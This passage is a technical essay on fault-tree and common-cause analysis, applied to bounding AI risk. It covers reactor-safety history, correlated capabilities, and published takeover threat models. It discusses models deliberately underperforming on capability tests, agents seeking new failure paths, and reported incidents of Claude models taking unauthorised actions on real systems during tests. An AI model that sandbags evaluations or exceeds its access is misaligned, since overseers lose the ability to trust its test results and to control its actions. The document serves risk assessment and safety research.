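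*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) showed that separate designs can fail together without a visible common cause such as a fire or flood. Some engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. To test whether such versions fail independently, students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent.

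Different programmers made mistakes on the same inputs without copying each other, because some inputs were harder to handle. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, one program in ten fails on any given hard input, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on average once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs chosen at random both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴, whereas assuming independence would give 10⁻⁶. This is the same hundredfold error as in the pair with β = 0.1, although the two programs share no defect, supplier or location. More generally, the chance that both fail is the variance in difficulty between inputs plus the square of the average failure rate, so it equals the independent figure only if all inputs are equally hard.

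### How the Reactor Safety Study handled shared causes

The study's analysts knew that common causes, which they called "common modes", were among their largest uncertainties. For one of the two reactor types they studied, the event trees contained about 130,000 possible accident sequences. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they first removed sequences that made no physical sense. For example, if all electric power has failed, there is no point in asking whether an electric pump works. This left about 650. They then removed sequences that were much less probable than others with a similar release of radioactivity, which left 78.

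The second cut could easily have removed important sequences, because a sequence with several failures looks improbable only if the failures are assumed to be independent. To avoid this, the analysts treated double and triple failures as single ones, which gave a maximum probability for each sequence. They dropped a sequence only if this maximum was about a hundred times lower than the probability of the leading sequences. This method is much safer than the truncation most programs use, because it doesn't rely on independence.

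Of the 78 remaining sequences, 51 involved the failure of only one system or component, so two safety systems could not fail together in them. The other 27 involved two systems, in only six combinations. The Commission concluded that this did much to "lay to rest" the endless questions about what might happen if something went wrong, at least for failures that begin inside the plant. But the Browns Ferry fire began inside a plant, and the analysts had to add fires of that kind after the draft.

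Where a link between failures seemed possible but its strength was unknown, the study interpolated between two limits. The lower limit was the product of the probabilities, which assumes independence. The upper limit was the smallest single probability, which is the Fréchet bound. The study took the geometric mean, the square root of the two limits multiplied together. For identical components that each fail with probability 10⁻³, the methods compare as follows:

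| Components that must all fail | Independent | Geometric mean | Beta factor (β = 0.1) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |

The geometric mean is a reasonable guess for two components but becomes hard to defend for larger groups, because each extra component lowers the estimate by a factor of about 32, even if the same flood would reach them all. It is a compromise between two assumptions and uses no information about how often components fail together.

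Lewis and colleagues judged the study's treatment of common causes inadequate and thought it might have made the estimates too low. They could not tell whether the overall probability of a core melt, about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, was too high or too low, because other parts of the study erred on the side of caution. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow, and one reason they gave was that common-cause failures could not be quantified.

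### Capabilities that rise together

AI risk models often make the same assumption of independence, with less justification. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and they consider this rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to be correlated. For example, they expect an AI model that is good at creating malware to be good at evading detection too. Better training and larger models are shared causes that improve many skills at once.

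Modelling the correlations properly is laborious. Jackson and colleagues note that five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45. Pairwise correlations alone don't capture every dependency, and an analyst needs 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, probabilities to specify fully how ten yes-or-no events depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra parameters can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them, and see this as a strong argument for models with few parameters.

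Double counting is another reason to keep the list of capabilities short. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that if an analyst gives one component failure two names, the software will count it as two failures. The idempotent law, X·X = X, doesn't remove the duplicate if the names are entered as X and Y. A threat model that lists "planning a long operation" and "recovering from setbacks" as separate requirements may contain the same mistake. If they are one ability with a probability of 0.1, multiplying the two entries gives 0.01, which is ten times too low.

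*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats dependence more carefully than a simple product would. It estimates annual harm from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To find the chance of success, it divides an attack into steps and multiplies:

P(attack succeeds) = p₁·p₂·…·pₖ

Each p is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the product is exact however strongly the steps depend on each other. But it is hard to get experts to supply these conditional probabilities.

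Suppose an attack has five steps, and an expert thinks it equally likely that AI helps attackers a great deal, giving them a 0.8 chance of success at every step, or very little, giving them a 0.2 chance. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is the average of 0.8⁵ and 0.2⁵, which is 0.16. An expert who uses the average chance of 0.5 for every step and multiplies the five together gets 0.03, about a fifth of the correct figure. The correct estimates for each step, given success at all the earlier ones, are 0.50, 0.68, 0.76, 0.79 and 0.80, because each success is further evidence that AI helps a great deal. Very few people would arrive at this sequence by intuition.

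The method reduces this problem by specifying the model's ability. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming that a certain benchmark task is the hardest the model can solve. This removes much of the uncertainty about the model's general ability, which would otherwise affect every step. Experts are still uncertain about how well a benchmark score translates into real attacks, and one who is wrong about that at one step is probably wrong in the same direction at the others.

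The method then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each probability from the experts' ranges and calculates the result. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. An analyst can also add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a parent of several steps. The paper mentions copulas, which link variables when nobody can identify the cause, but leaves them out of its application to cyberattacks for simplicity.

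The paper also acknowledges that it does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose there are either 10 attackers, each with a 0.1 chance of success, or 30, each with a 0.3 chance, and both cases are equally likely. The expected number of successful attacks is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives 20 × 0.2, or 4.

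Positive correlation between inputs makes the output of an AND gate more likely than it would be if they were independent, and the output of an OR gate less likely. For example, if an attacker has two alternative routes, each with a 0.3 chance of success, at least one works with probability 0.51 if they are independent. If both depend entirely on the same skill, they succeed or fail together and the probability is 0.3. The method combines alternative attack paths as if they were independent, so it would overstate this part of the risk when the paths are positively correlated. In a tree with both kinds of gate, assuming independence could overstate or understate the total risk.

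### Holding one capability down

Correlation can make an estimate obtained by multiplying the events' probabilities wrong by several orders of magnitude. The cap P(T) ≤ P(E) for a necessary event E still holds, because it doesn't assume independence.

The cap does depend on counting every source of E, however. Suppose that T needs both E and F, and that one shared cause, Z, can bring about both. Write E₁ and F₁ for the causes that produce only E or only F. Then E = E₁ + Z and F = F₁ + Z, so

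T = (E₁ + Z)·(F₁ + Z) = Z + E₁·F₁

Z is now a cut set by itself, and P(E) has to include it. For an AI model, E₁ might be hacking skill learned from material about hacking, while Z might be general programming ability good enough to work out the same techniques. A developer that considers only the specialised material has estimated only P(E₁), which is not an upper bound on P(T).

Correlation also means that the cap can change when a developer learns something about a different capability. In the electricity grid example, the probability that the agent can plan a long operation is 0.2, and the probability that it can carry out the shutdown is 0.05. If every agent able to carry out the shutdown can also plan, discovering that this agent can plan raises the probability that it can carry out the shutdown from 0.05 to 0.25, and the cap rises with it. Clear evidence that the agent cannot plan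 would lower the cap, because the developer could be more confident that it cannot carry out the shutdown.

The greatest practical difficulty is keeping E absent while everything else improves. Filtering the training data can remove E₁, but removing Z would make the model worse at the work people want it for. In an invented example, a developer removes cyberattack material from a model's training data. This lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, but the developer's previous model scored 30%. The filtered model keeps 50 of the 60 points of improvement, or about 83%.

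A result like this is plausible because much of hacking is programming. A model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code and finding its bugs will also get better at finding bugs an attacker can exploit.

The filtering would still double the model's failure rate, from 10% to 20%, which could matter in an operation with many steps. If an attack needed ten independent successes in a row on tasks like those in the test, the chance of completing it would fall from 35% to 11%. But if the model always fails on the same few kinds of task, an attacker can plan around them, so the filtering helps less. Either way, an analyst could not set the hacking capability to FALSE in a fault tree for this model.

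Other capabilities may be easier to remove. Making a particular weapon might depend on facts that appear in few documents and that a model can't easily work out from general knowledge. In that case, Z is small and filtering could remove most of P(E). A developer that bases a safety argument on one missing capability should therefore prefer a capability that depends on rare information over one that comes with general skill, and should retest for it whenever the model's general ability improves.

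### Inability claims that fail together

Shared causes can also affect the evidence that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a hazard needs three capabilities and a developer claims that its model lacks each of them, with a 5% chance that each claim is wrong. If the errors are independent, all three claims are wrong with probability 0.000125. If a fifth of the errors come from a weakness common to all the tests, the beta factor formula gives about 0.01, which is 80 times as high.

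The labelling method that Vesely and colleagues use for components works for tests as well. In this invented example, each row is one of the three claims:

| The model cannot… | Agent software | Grading | Assumes the model tried its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan a long operation | developer's own | automatic | yes |
| break into a network | developer's own | automatic | yes |
| avoid detection | contractor's | human experts | yes |

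The tests behind the first two claims use the same software and grading, so a badly designed agent could make the model look incapable in both cases. The contractor's test protects against that. But all three claims assume that the model tried its best, so they would all be wrong if it deliberately underperformed. Another skill test would not help, because it would rely on the same assumption. The developer would need different evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings.

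Expert judgement has a similar weakness when the experts are simulated. To save time, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also tried using a language model to estimate probabilities while playing five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and averaged the answers. In validation tests, the simulated estimates agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. Still, five characters played by one model share its training data and its blind spots. If n estimates have equal variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of their average is

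σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging the estimates of five independent experts reduces the variance by 80%. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it by only 16%, and adding more characters could never reduce it by more than 20%. Human experts who have read the same reports have this problem too, though probably to a lesser degree. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the estimates would come from the same kind of system whose risks they are supposed to measure. If models of that kind consistently underestimate what AI can do, the capability tests and the risk estimates could err in the same direction.

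Using outside evaluators with their own tools reduces the overlap between tests, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that some overlap will remain, because a capability that one team finds hard to draw out of a model is probably hard for other teams too. A developer that relies on several inability claims should therefore publish both the product of the error probabilities and the smallest of them, which is valid whatever the tests have in common. For the developer with two claims, these figures are 0.25% and 5%. If only the first is low enough to justify releasing the model, the safety argument depends on the tests being independent, and the developer has to show that they are.

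## Paths the tree leaves out

The algebra of cut sets covers only the paths in the tree. An *unmodelled path* is a real way to reach the top event that the tree omits, and one such path defeats a single-capability bound if it avoids the capability. Vesely and colleagues warn that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive", because an analyst includes only those that seem most credible. An incomplete tree is good enough for finding a design's main weaknesses, since a forgotten minor fault seldom changes which repair matters most, but it is a much weaker basis for claiming that something cannot happen.

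### The relay that students miss

Vesely and colleagues often set the pressure tank as a workshop exercise. The students' most common error was to go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch. This misses relay K2, which can keep the pump running whatever the switch does. The error is natural because the switch is meant to stop the pump when the tank is full.

If we set aside ruptures caused by a defect in the tank, the students' tree and the correct one are:

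students: rupture = S·(S1 + K1 + R)

correct: rupture = K2 + S·(S1 + K1 + R)

In the students' tree, the pressure switch S belongs to every minimal cut set, so it looks like a necessary event, and a perfect switch would seem to make overfilling impossible. The three cut sets they found have a combined probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The relay they missed fails with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵, about 1,900 times as high. The students' algebra is correct, so checking it would not reveal the omission.

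Comparing the bound with the true risk might not reveal the omission either. The students' tree implies that a rupture is no more probable than a failure of the switch, which has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The true probability of a rupture is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the bound happens to hold. If an engineer relies on the bound and installs a better switch, which fails only once in a million times, the bound drops to 10⁻⁶. But the true probability stays at about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 30 times the new bound.

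Vesely and colleagues teach analysts to prevent this mistake by looking only for the immediate cause at each step. The tank bursts because the pump ran too long, and the pump ran too long because K2's contacts stayed closed. When a component is in the wrong state, the analyst considers three kinds of fault. In a primary fault, the component fails under conditions it was built for, and in a secondary fault, it fails under conditions it was not built for. In a command fault, it works properly but responds to a wrong signal. K2 sticking is a primary fault. K2 staying closed because its coil still has power is a command fault, and the pressure switch enters the tree only at that point.

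The same questions are useful for AI safeguards. A filter meant to block dangerous requests might miss one of a kind it was trained to recognise, or one in a language its training did not include. It might also work as designed and let a request through because another program has wrongly listed the user as an approved researcher. A developer who measures only how often the filter misses familiar kinds of request has covered only its primary faults.

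### A bound that allows for unknown paths

When some of the cut sets in a tree lack the capability E, the corrected limit on P(T) is P(E) plus the probabilities of those cut sets. To allow for paths that nobody has thought of, the correction has to cover every path without E, whether or not it is in the tree:

P(T) ≤ P(E) + P(paths without E)

An analyst cannot calculate the last term from the tree and has to estimate it in some other way.

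In the invented example of the electricity grid, E is the agent's ability to carry out the shutdown once it has access, and both of the known cut sets contain it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the analysts have overlooked a route that does not need E, and a 10% chance that the agent would succeed by such a route within the year if one existed. The last term is then 0.01:

| P(E) | Limit according to the tree | Limit including unmodelled paths |
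|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Lowering P(E) from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the capability 50 times less likely but lowers the corrected limit by a factor of only about 5.5. Eliminating E altogether would then lower the limit only slightly further. The developer would do better to look for the missing route or add a defence that does not depend on knowing it, such as manual controls that let the grid's operators restore power without the agent.

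Setting a very low limit on the hazard's probability requires great confidence that the list of routes is complete. To show that the chance of this shutdown is below one in a million, the developer would have to be more than 99.999% sure that the analysts had not overlooked a route, even if E were certainly absent. That much confidence seems hard to justify when the list covers ways to attack a power grid.

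When a calculated probability is extremely small, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that in the 1960s a contractor gave an estimate to the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American nuclear power until 1975. The contractor put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first major accident. The agency sensibly decided that such numbers would not help the safety report it was working on.

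Analysts can at least show in the tree that there may be other routes to the accident. Vesely and colleagues use a diamond for an event not broken down further, either because it matters little or because information is lacking. An analyst could put a diamond labelled "any other route" directly under the top event, as an input to an OR gate. Setting E to FALSE would then leave one cut set, {any other route}, instead of none. The software could no longer report that the accident was impossible, though the diamond would not show how likely the other routes are.

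### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers worried about missing paths long before the Reactor Safety Study. In 1953, the head of statistics at Hanford, where General Electric ran reactors that made plutonium for weapons, proposed calculating the probability of a disaster from chains of small malfunctions and mistakes. Within eight months, according to Bartel, the company realised that it could not get realistic results, partly because its staff struggled to imagine all the possible paths to failure.

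By the early 1970s fault trees had improved, but the difficulty remained. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, explains that estimating realistic odds of a meltdown required enough data and engineers imaginative enough to identify the many important sequences of malfunctions. The study it describes also faced political pressure, because some officials wanted it to prove that reactors were safe. Its executive summary presented very low probabilities with more assurance than the calculations justified.

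When Lewis and colleagues reviewed the study in 1978, they did not expect it to list every possible accident, because they considered it conceptually impossible for a fault tree or event tree to be complete in the mathematical sense. They wanted reasonable assurance that the omitted accidents added little to the risk, and they counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the total. The study had done fairly well by this standard. Analysts had recalculated several accident sequences since its publication, but nobody had found a new one that doubled the estimate. Even so, some of the reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

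The accident record was too short to confirm the study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. If there has been no accident in n years of operation, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/n. The largest commercial reactors had accumulated roughly 300 reactor-years, which gives a limit of 1% per year, or 200 times the study's estimate.

Precursors, the early stages of accidents that stop before doing serious damage, are more informative because they are more common. If a certain failure leads to a core melt one time in a hundred, there should be about a hundred such failures for every melt. Lewis and colleagues reasoned that if the study had missed major accident sequences, precursors of those sequences might have begun to appear. Nobody had recognised any, except possibly the Browns Ferry fire. Some of the reviewers concluded that missing sequences would multiply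 the risk by a small factor at most, not by ten or more.

One of them, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could give such high confidence for a system as complex as a nuclear plant, whose total risk includes many accident sequences that nobody knows about. This seems the right objection to a claim of very low risk, because having seen no precursors is reassuring only if people would have recognised them.

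The study had given its results a margin of error of a factor of five, which Lewis and colleagues considered too small. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which did research for the industry, compared their review with its own and agreed on most points. It too found the error bars too small, by a factor of 13. But it calculated that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than four.

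In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. On 28 March, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump in the secondary cooling system had failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps that the core needed. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

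Officials had hoped the study would reassure people, so the accident was embarrassing. If American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the study's estimate implies a chance of about 2.5% of a core melt in that time. The chance would have been about 10% if the risk was four times the estimate, and only 0.2% if it was a twelfth of the estimate, as EPRI thought most likely. One accident can't establish a rate, and the study had not analysed a reactor of this design, but the accident is evidence against the view that the study was far too pessimistic.

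Bartel notes that the study's analysis of Surry, the one pressurised-water reactor it examined, also left out any sequence in which operators turned off pumps they needed because someone had misread a meter.

Yet the accident at Three Mile Island also revived the method. Before the study, safety work had focused on large breaks in the cooling system. The study found that small leaks and operator error contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. The accident combined a small leak with operator error. The commissions that investigated it called for greater use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman called the method important for licensing, reactor design and inspections.

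Bartel quotes Robert Budnitz, one of the study's reviewers, who said in 2015 that, looking back after 40 years, the study had missed no important accident sequences. His view carries some weight because he had been a critic of the study. But the study mainly covered accidents that begin inside a plant running at full power, and his claim holds for Three Mile Island only if a "sequence" means a broad class of accidents, such as small leaks that lead to a core melt.

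A list of broad classes is much easier to complete than a list of detailed paths, but the details determine whether an event is necessary. At Three Mile Island, the operators turned off pumps that could have kept the core covered. An analyst could have included small leaks in the tree and still missed this path by assuming that they would melt the core only if the emergency pumps broke down.

### A list or a principle

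An analyst might believe that every path to T needs E either because E appears in every path on a list, or because a principle applies to all possible paths, including those nobody has imagined.

In one of Vesely and colleagues' examples of the INHIBIT gate, petrol in a fuel line can freeze only if its temperature falls below the freezing point. This requirement rests on a principle, so it holds whether the cause is cold weather, a broken heater or something nobody has considered. An engineer who keeps the line warm enough does not need to list the possible causes. The catalyst in their other example is a less secure requirement, because a chemist might find another catalyst that works.

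In the corrected bound, a true principle makes P(paths without E) zero, while a list gives no figure for this term. Someone could be wrong about a principle or apply it where it does not hold, but then the term is at most the probability of that mistake. More ingenuity in finding new paths does not increase it.

The claim that the tank cannot overfill unless the pressure switch fails came from an incomplete list. The tank also cannot burst unless the pressure inside exceeds what its walls can bear at the time, but that claim follows from physics. The relief valve that Vesely and colleagues recommend has the advantage of responding to the pressure itself, so it works whether the pump is still running because of K2, the pressure switch or a part that nobody put in the tree. The engineer still has to show that the valve will open and that it is large enough. A tank with a bad weld could burst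 at a pressure too low to open the valve.

Principles of this kind most often concern physical requirements that cleverness cannot remove. A nuclear explosion needs fissile material. A model cannot run without computing hardware, and it cannot break into a distant computer without some connection to it.

Requirements for knowledge or skill are usually less firm, because they tend to be based on how people have done something so far. Someone who lacks a skill may be able to buy the finished product, hire an expert, copy an existing design or make up for poor judgement with thousands of attempts. A future attack may therefore not require understanding a particular technique, even if every known attack did.

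Defining a capability more broadly makes it easier to argue that the hazard requires it, but harder to argue that the agent lacks it. In the grid example, if E means being able to operate the grid's control software, it may be necessary only for the routes on the list. If E means being able to bring about a shutdown by any means, including through other people, it is necessary by definition. But to show that the agent lacks this ability, the developer would have to show that it cannot cause the shutdown, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. For some hazards, there may be no definition of E that lets the developer argue convincingly both that E is necessary and that the agent lacks it.

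Touzet and colleagues studied regulation in five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They want the same for AI, but concede that current models are too opaque to support strong guarantees, and they call for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe. Such a proof could supply the principle that a single-capability bound needs, but it would apply only to the system it describes. An engineer who set up the system differently could lose the guarantee without noticing.

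### Other ways to search

Where no principle is available, engineers can look for missing paths by starting from the parts instead of the accident, as in a failure modes and effects analysis. This would easily have revealed the students' error, because K2 is on the parts list and someone would have had to ask what happens if it sticks closed.

Event trees start from an initiating event instead. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can create highly convincing phishing schemes. The analyst then asks whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences can detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. Working forward this way can reveal harms that nobody had chosen as a top event.

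Event trees also leave out some paths. In this example, the dangerous branch continues only if the defences fail to detect the attack, so the tree omits attacks that defenders detect but can't stop. Lewis and colleagues describe event trees and fault trees as ways of selecting a manageable part of the same enormous web of possible sequences, and consider it pointless to argue about which is better. Using both gives analysts a second chance to remember something they left out, but neither method supplies knowledge they don't have.

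Analysts use *system-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, to look for accidents that can happen without any part breaking. They describe the system as a set of nested control loops, in which controllers give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask how the controller could create a hazard, for instance by giving it at the wrong time or not giving it at all. Then they ask what could lead the controller to make that mistake.

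Three Mile Island shows why this is useful. The operators were controllers, turning off the pumps was an unsafe command, and the false indication that the relief valve had closed was bad feedback. These are easy to identify in hindsight, but an analyst using STPA would at least have had to ask when turning off the pumps would be dangerous and what might make it seem right. Touzet and colleagues apply the method to a company that releases a language model. In their example, an automated system that enforces the company's policy approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, and the person who could override it acts too late.

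STPA produces scenarios rather than probabilities, so it cannot by itself supply the missing term in the corrected bound. It also depends on how the analysts draw the control loops. If they leave out a connection, they will probably not ask what could go wrong through it.

Near misses can reveal paths that nobody imagined. Lewis and colleagues describe a test at a German reactor of American design, which showed that the system for shutting the reactor down quickly was out of order. There was no accident, but the Commission's staff used the discovery to check the Reactor Safety Study. One failure in 659 reactor-years is about 1.5 × 10⁻³ per year. If engineers test the system every month, a fault goes unnoticed for an average of two weeks, so the probability that the system is out of order when the reactor needs it is

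1.5 × 10⁻³ × 2/52 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

This was four to five times the study's estimate. A single failure is a small sample, but it happened in real operation rather than in a model of how the parts should behave.

Near misses reveal only paths that have already begun to occur, and only if someone notices and reports them. This is a serious limitation for AI because, according to Jackson and colleagues, near misses involving AI are poorly documented. For example, public records of software vulnerabilities typically do not indicate whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

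### AI systems that find new paths

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were sceptical that anyone could cover the whole range of AI risks. Analysts have to choose a small number of scenarios, so many current methods may effectively produce lower bounds on the risk. There is no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough, and coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established lists of attack methods. Lower bounds are still useful for comparing safeguards or finding the most important paths, but a developer who wants to show that a risk is acceptably low needs an upper bound. A developer who concludes that the hazard needs E because a handful of scenarios all need it is treating a partial list as complete.

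Wisakanto and colleagues argue that fault trees may be insufficient for AI because an AI system can "actively generate novel failure paths". Like a human attacker, an agent with a goal may look for another route when one is blocked, and it might find one that its developers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

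In the corrected bound, P(paths without E) may therefore change when P(E) does. In the grid example, lowering P(E) from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the limit from 0.02 to 0.011. But if blocking E makes the agent look harder for alternatives, and this doubles the probability of the unmodelled paths, the limit rises to 0.021, slightly above the original 0.02. A more capable agent could also make these paths more likely, even if E remained absent.

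Wisakanto and colleagues point out that modern AI models do not divide neatly into parts, so analysts have no parts list to work through. They propose classifying an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do and the areas of life it could affect. Analysts trace paths forward from the system's features and backward from the possible harms. This is more thorough than picking a few well-known scenarios, but people still have to write the categories, so Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample margin for risks that nobody can foresee.

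In 2026, several safety tests went wrong through a path that had little to do with the models' ingenuity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. In each case, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's first disclosure, the models were looking for a secret hidden on a practice network, and the task did not prescribe a method.

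A model needs a connection to get into a distant system, and the incidents are consistent with that principle. The claim that there was no connection was false. The test environment was already open, so the models did not need to break out. Someone assessing the tests might have listed "the model breaks out of the test environment" as the only cause of "the model reaches the internet", and concluded that a model unable to break out was safe to test. This would repeat the students' error with K2.

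Somebody may also connect the model on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so isolation was not one of the safeguards. A tree for these hazards needs at least three inputs to the OR gate under "the model has a connection": the model breaks out, somebody makes a mistake, or somebody grants access on purpose.

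Anthropic's first search for incidents also had a gap. It examined about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

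The wider search is much stronger evidence than the original one, but it relies on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, and they may share blind spots. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so one faulty set-up could affect many runs. A simple precaution would be to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before every run. Like the relief valve on the tank, this checks for the dangerous condition whatever its cause. It could still miss a connection that works only for certain addresses, so testers would also need to monitor outgoing traffic during the run.

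## Published AI threat models put to the test

Published AI threat models rarely specify their gates, so anyone looking for a necessary event usually has to draw the fault tree first. Four well-known hazards make good test cases: a takeover by superintelligent AI, a $100 billion cyberattack on the American power grid, a biological weapon attack, and sabotage by an AI company's own models. Only the takeover has a published fault tree. For the other three, readers have to infer the gates from prose and might disagree about them.

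### A takeover by superintelligent AI

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used a fault tree to show how an AI system far more intelligent than people could seize control from humanity. It starts with a "seed AI", which can improve its own software or hardware. The seed AI produces better and better successors until one is superintelligent and has a large enough advantage to take over the world. The top event is that this system then uses its advantage to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

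- P: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- S: people create a seed AI.
- F: containment fails.
- G: human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- O: the AI does not make its own goals safe.
- D: nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

In symbols, T = P·S·F·G·O·D. Barrett and Baum break S, F and G down further. Without that breakdown, the tree would have one minimal cut set and all six events would be necessary.

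They list seven routes to a seed AI. Five are new designs: a network of AI systems that becomes generally intelligent, any other AI with human-level general ability, a specialist in AI research, a system based partly on the brain, and a catch-all. The sixth is a complete copy of a human brain, which requires scanning the brain, turning the scan into a digital model and running it, and the seventh is another catch-all.

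The text is inconsistent about containment. One sentence puts "or" between the failure of limits on self-improvement and the failure to contain a superintelligent system, and the next puts "and" between them. Only "and" makes sense, because a superintelligent system that remains contained has not gained the advantage. Pairing the six ways for the AI to become superintelligent (three fast and three slow) with the two ways for containment to fail (nobody uses any, or the AI escapes) gives 12 combinations.

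Safe goals are harder to model. One of the diagrams separates measures taken while the AI is improving itself from four kinds built in beforehand: safe goals, stable goals, openness to further training, and a catch-all. Barrett and Baum did not know whether the AI would need only one working measure or all of them, so they labelled both gates "AND/OR?". The table shows how much the answer matters. For illustration, the last column gives each of the five measures an independent 50% chance of failing.

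| Gate joining the two stages | Gate joining the four built-in measures | Minimal cut sets in the whole tree | Measures whose failure is necessary | Chance that G occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 84 | all five | 3% |
| AND | OR | 336 | only those taken during self-improvement | 47% |
| OR | AND | 168 | none | 53% |
| OR | OR | 420 | none | 97% |

The measures are equally reliable in every row, so the chance of failure ranges from 3% to 97% only because the gates differ. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, which seems wise, but they suggest that an analyst could assign one to each combination of gates.

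Only P, O and D are in every cut set, whichever gates are correct, and none of them is a skill that a developer could test for and remove. P is a fact about what is possible, while O and D concern the AI's motives. O may become less likely as AI improves. Barrett and Baum cite writers who think that sufficiently intelligent minds become altruistic and cooperative, and others who think that almost any simple goal, even playing chess well, could lead an AI to hoard the world's resources. If the first group were right, the hazard would not always become more likely as intelligence increased, but relying on that without evidence from sufficiently intelligent systems would be reckless.

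All seven routes to a seed AI require one capability, self-improvement. It is necessary because Barrett and Baum modelled only catastrophes that begin with it, though they say that other AI scenarios might also do great harm. Their catch-all branches allow for unknown kinds of seed AI but not for unknown kinds of catastrophe. A developer who proved that a system could not improve itself would therefore have ruled out this top event, but might still have to worry about other catastrophes.

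### A chain of premises or many routes

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides a similar catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith's probability for each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI with advanced skills, planning and strategic awareness becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
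| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do very great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

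Carlsmith estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several premises, which is valid because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The premise about what AI can do lowers the risk only to 65%. Most of the remaining reduction comes from premises about how people build AI and whether they can stop it once it misbehaves. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

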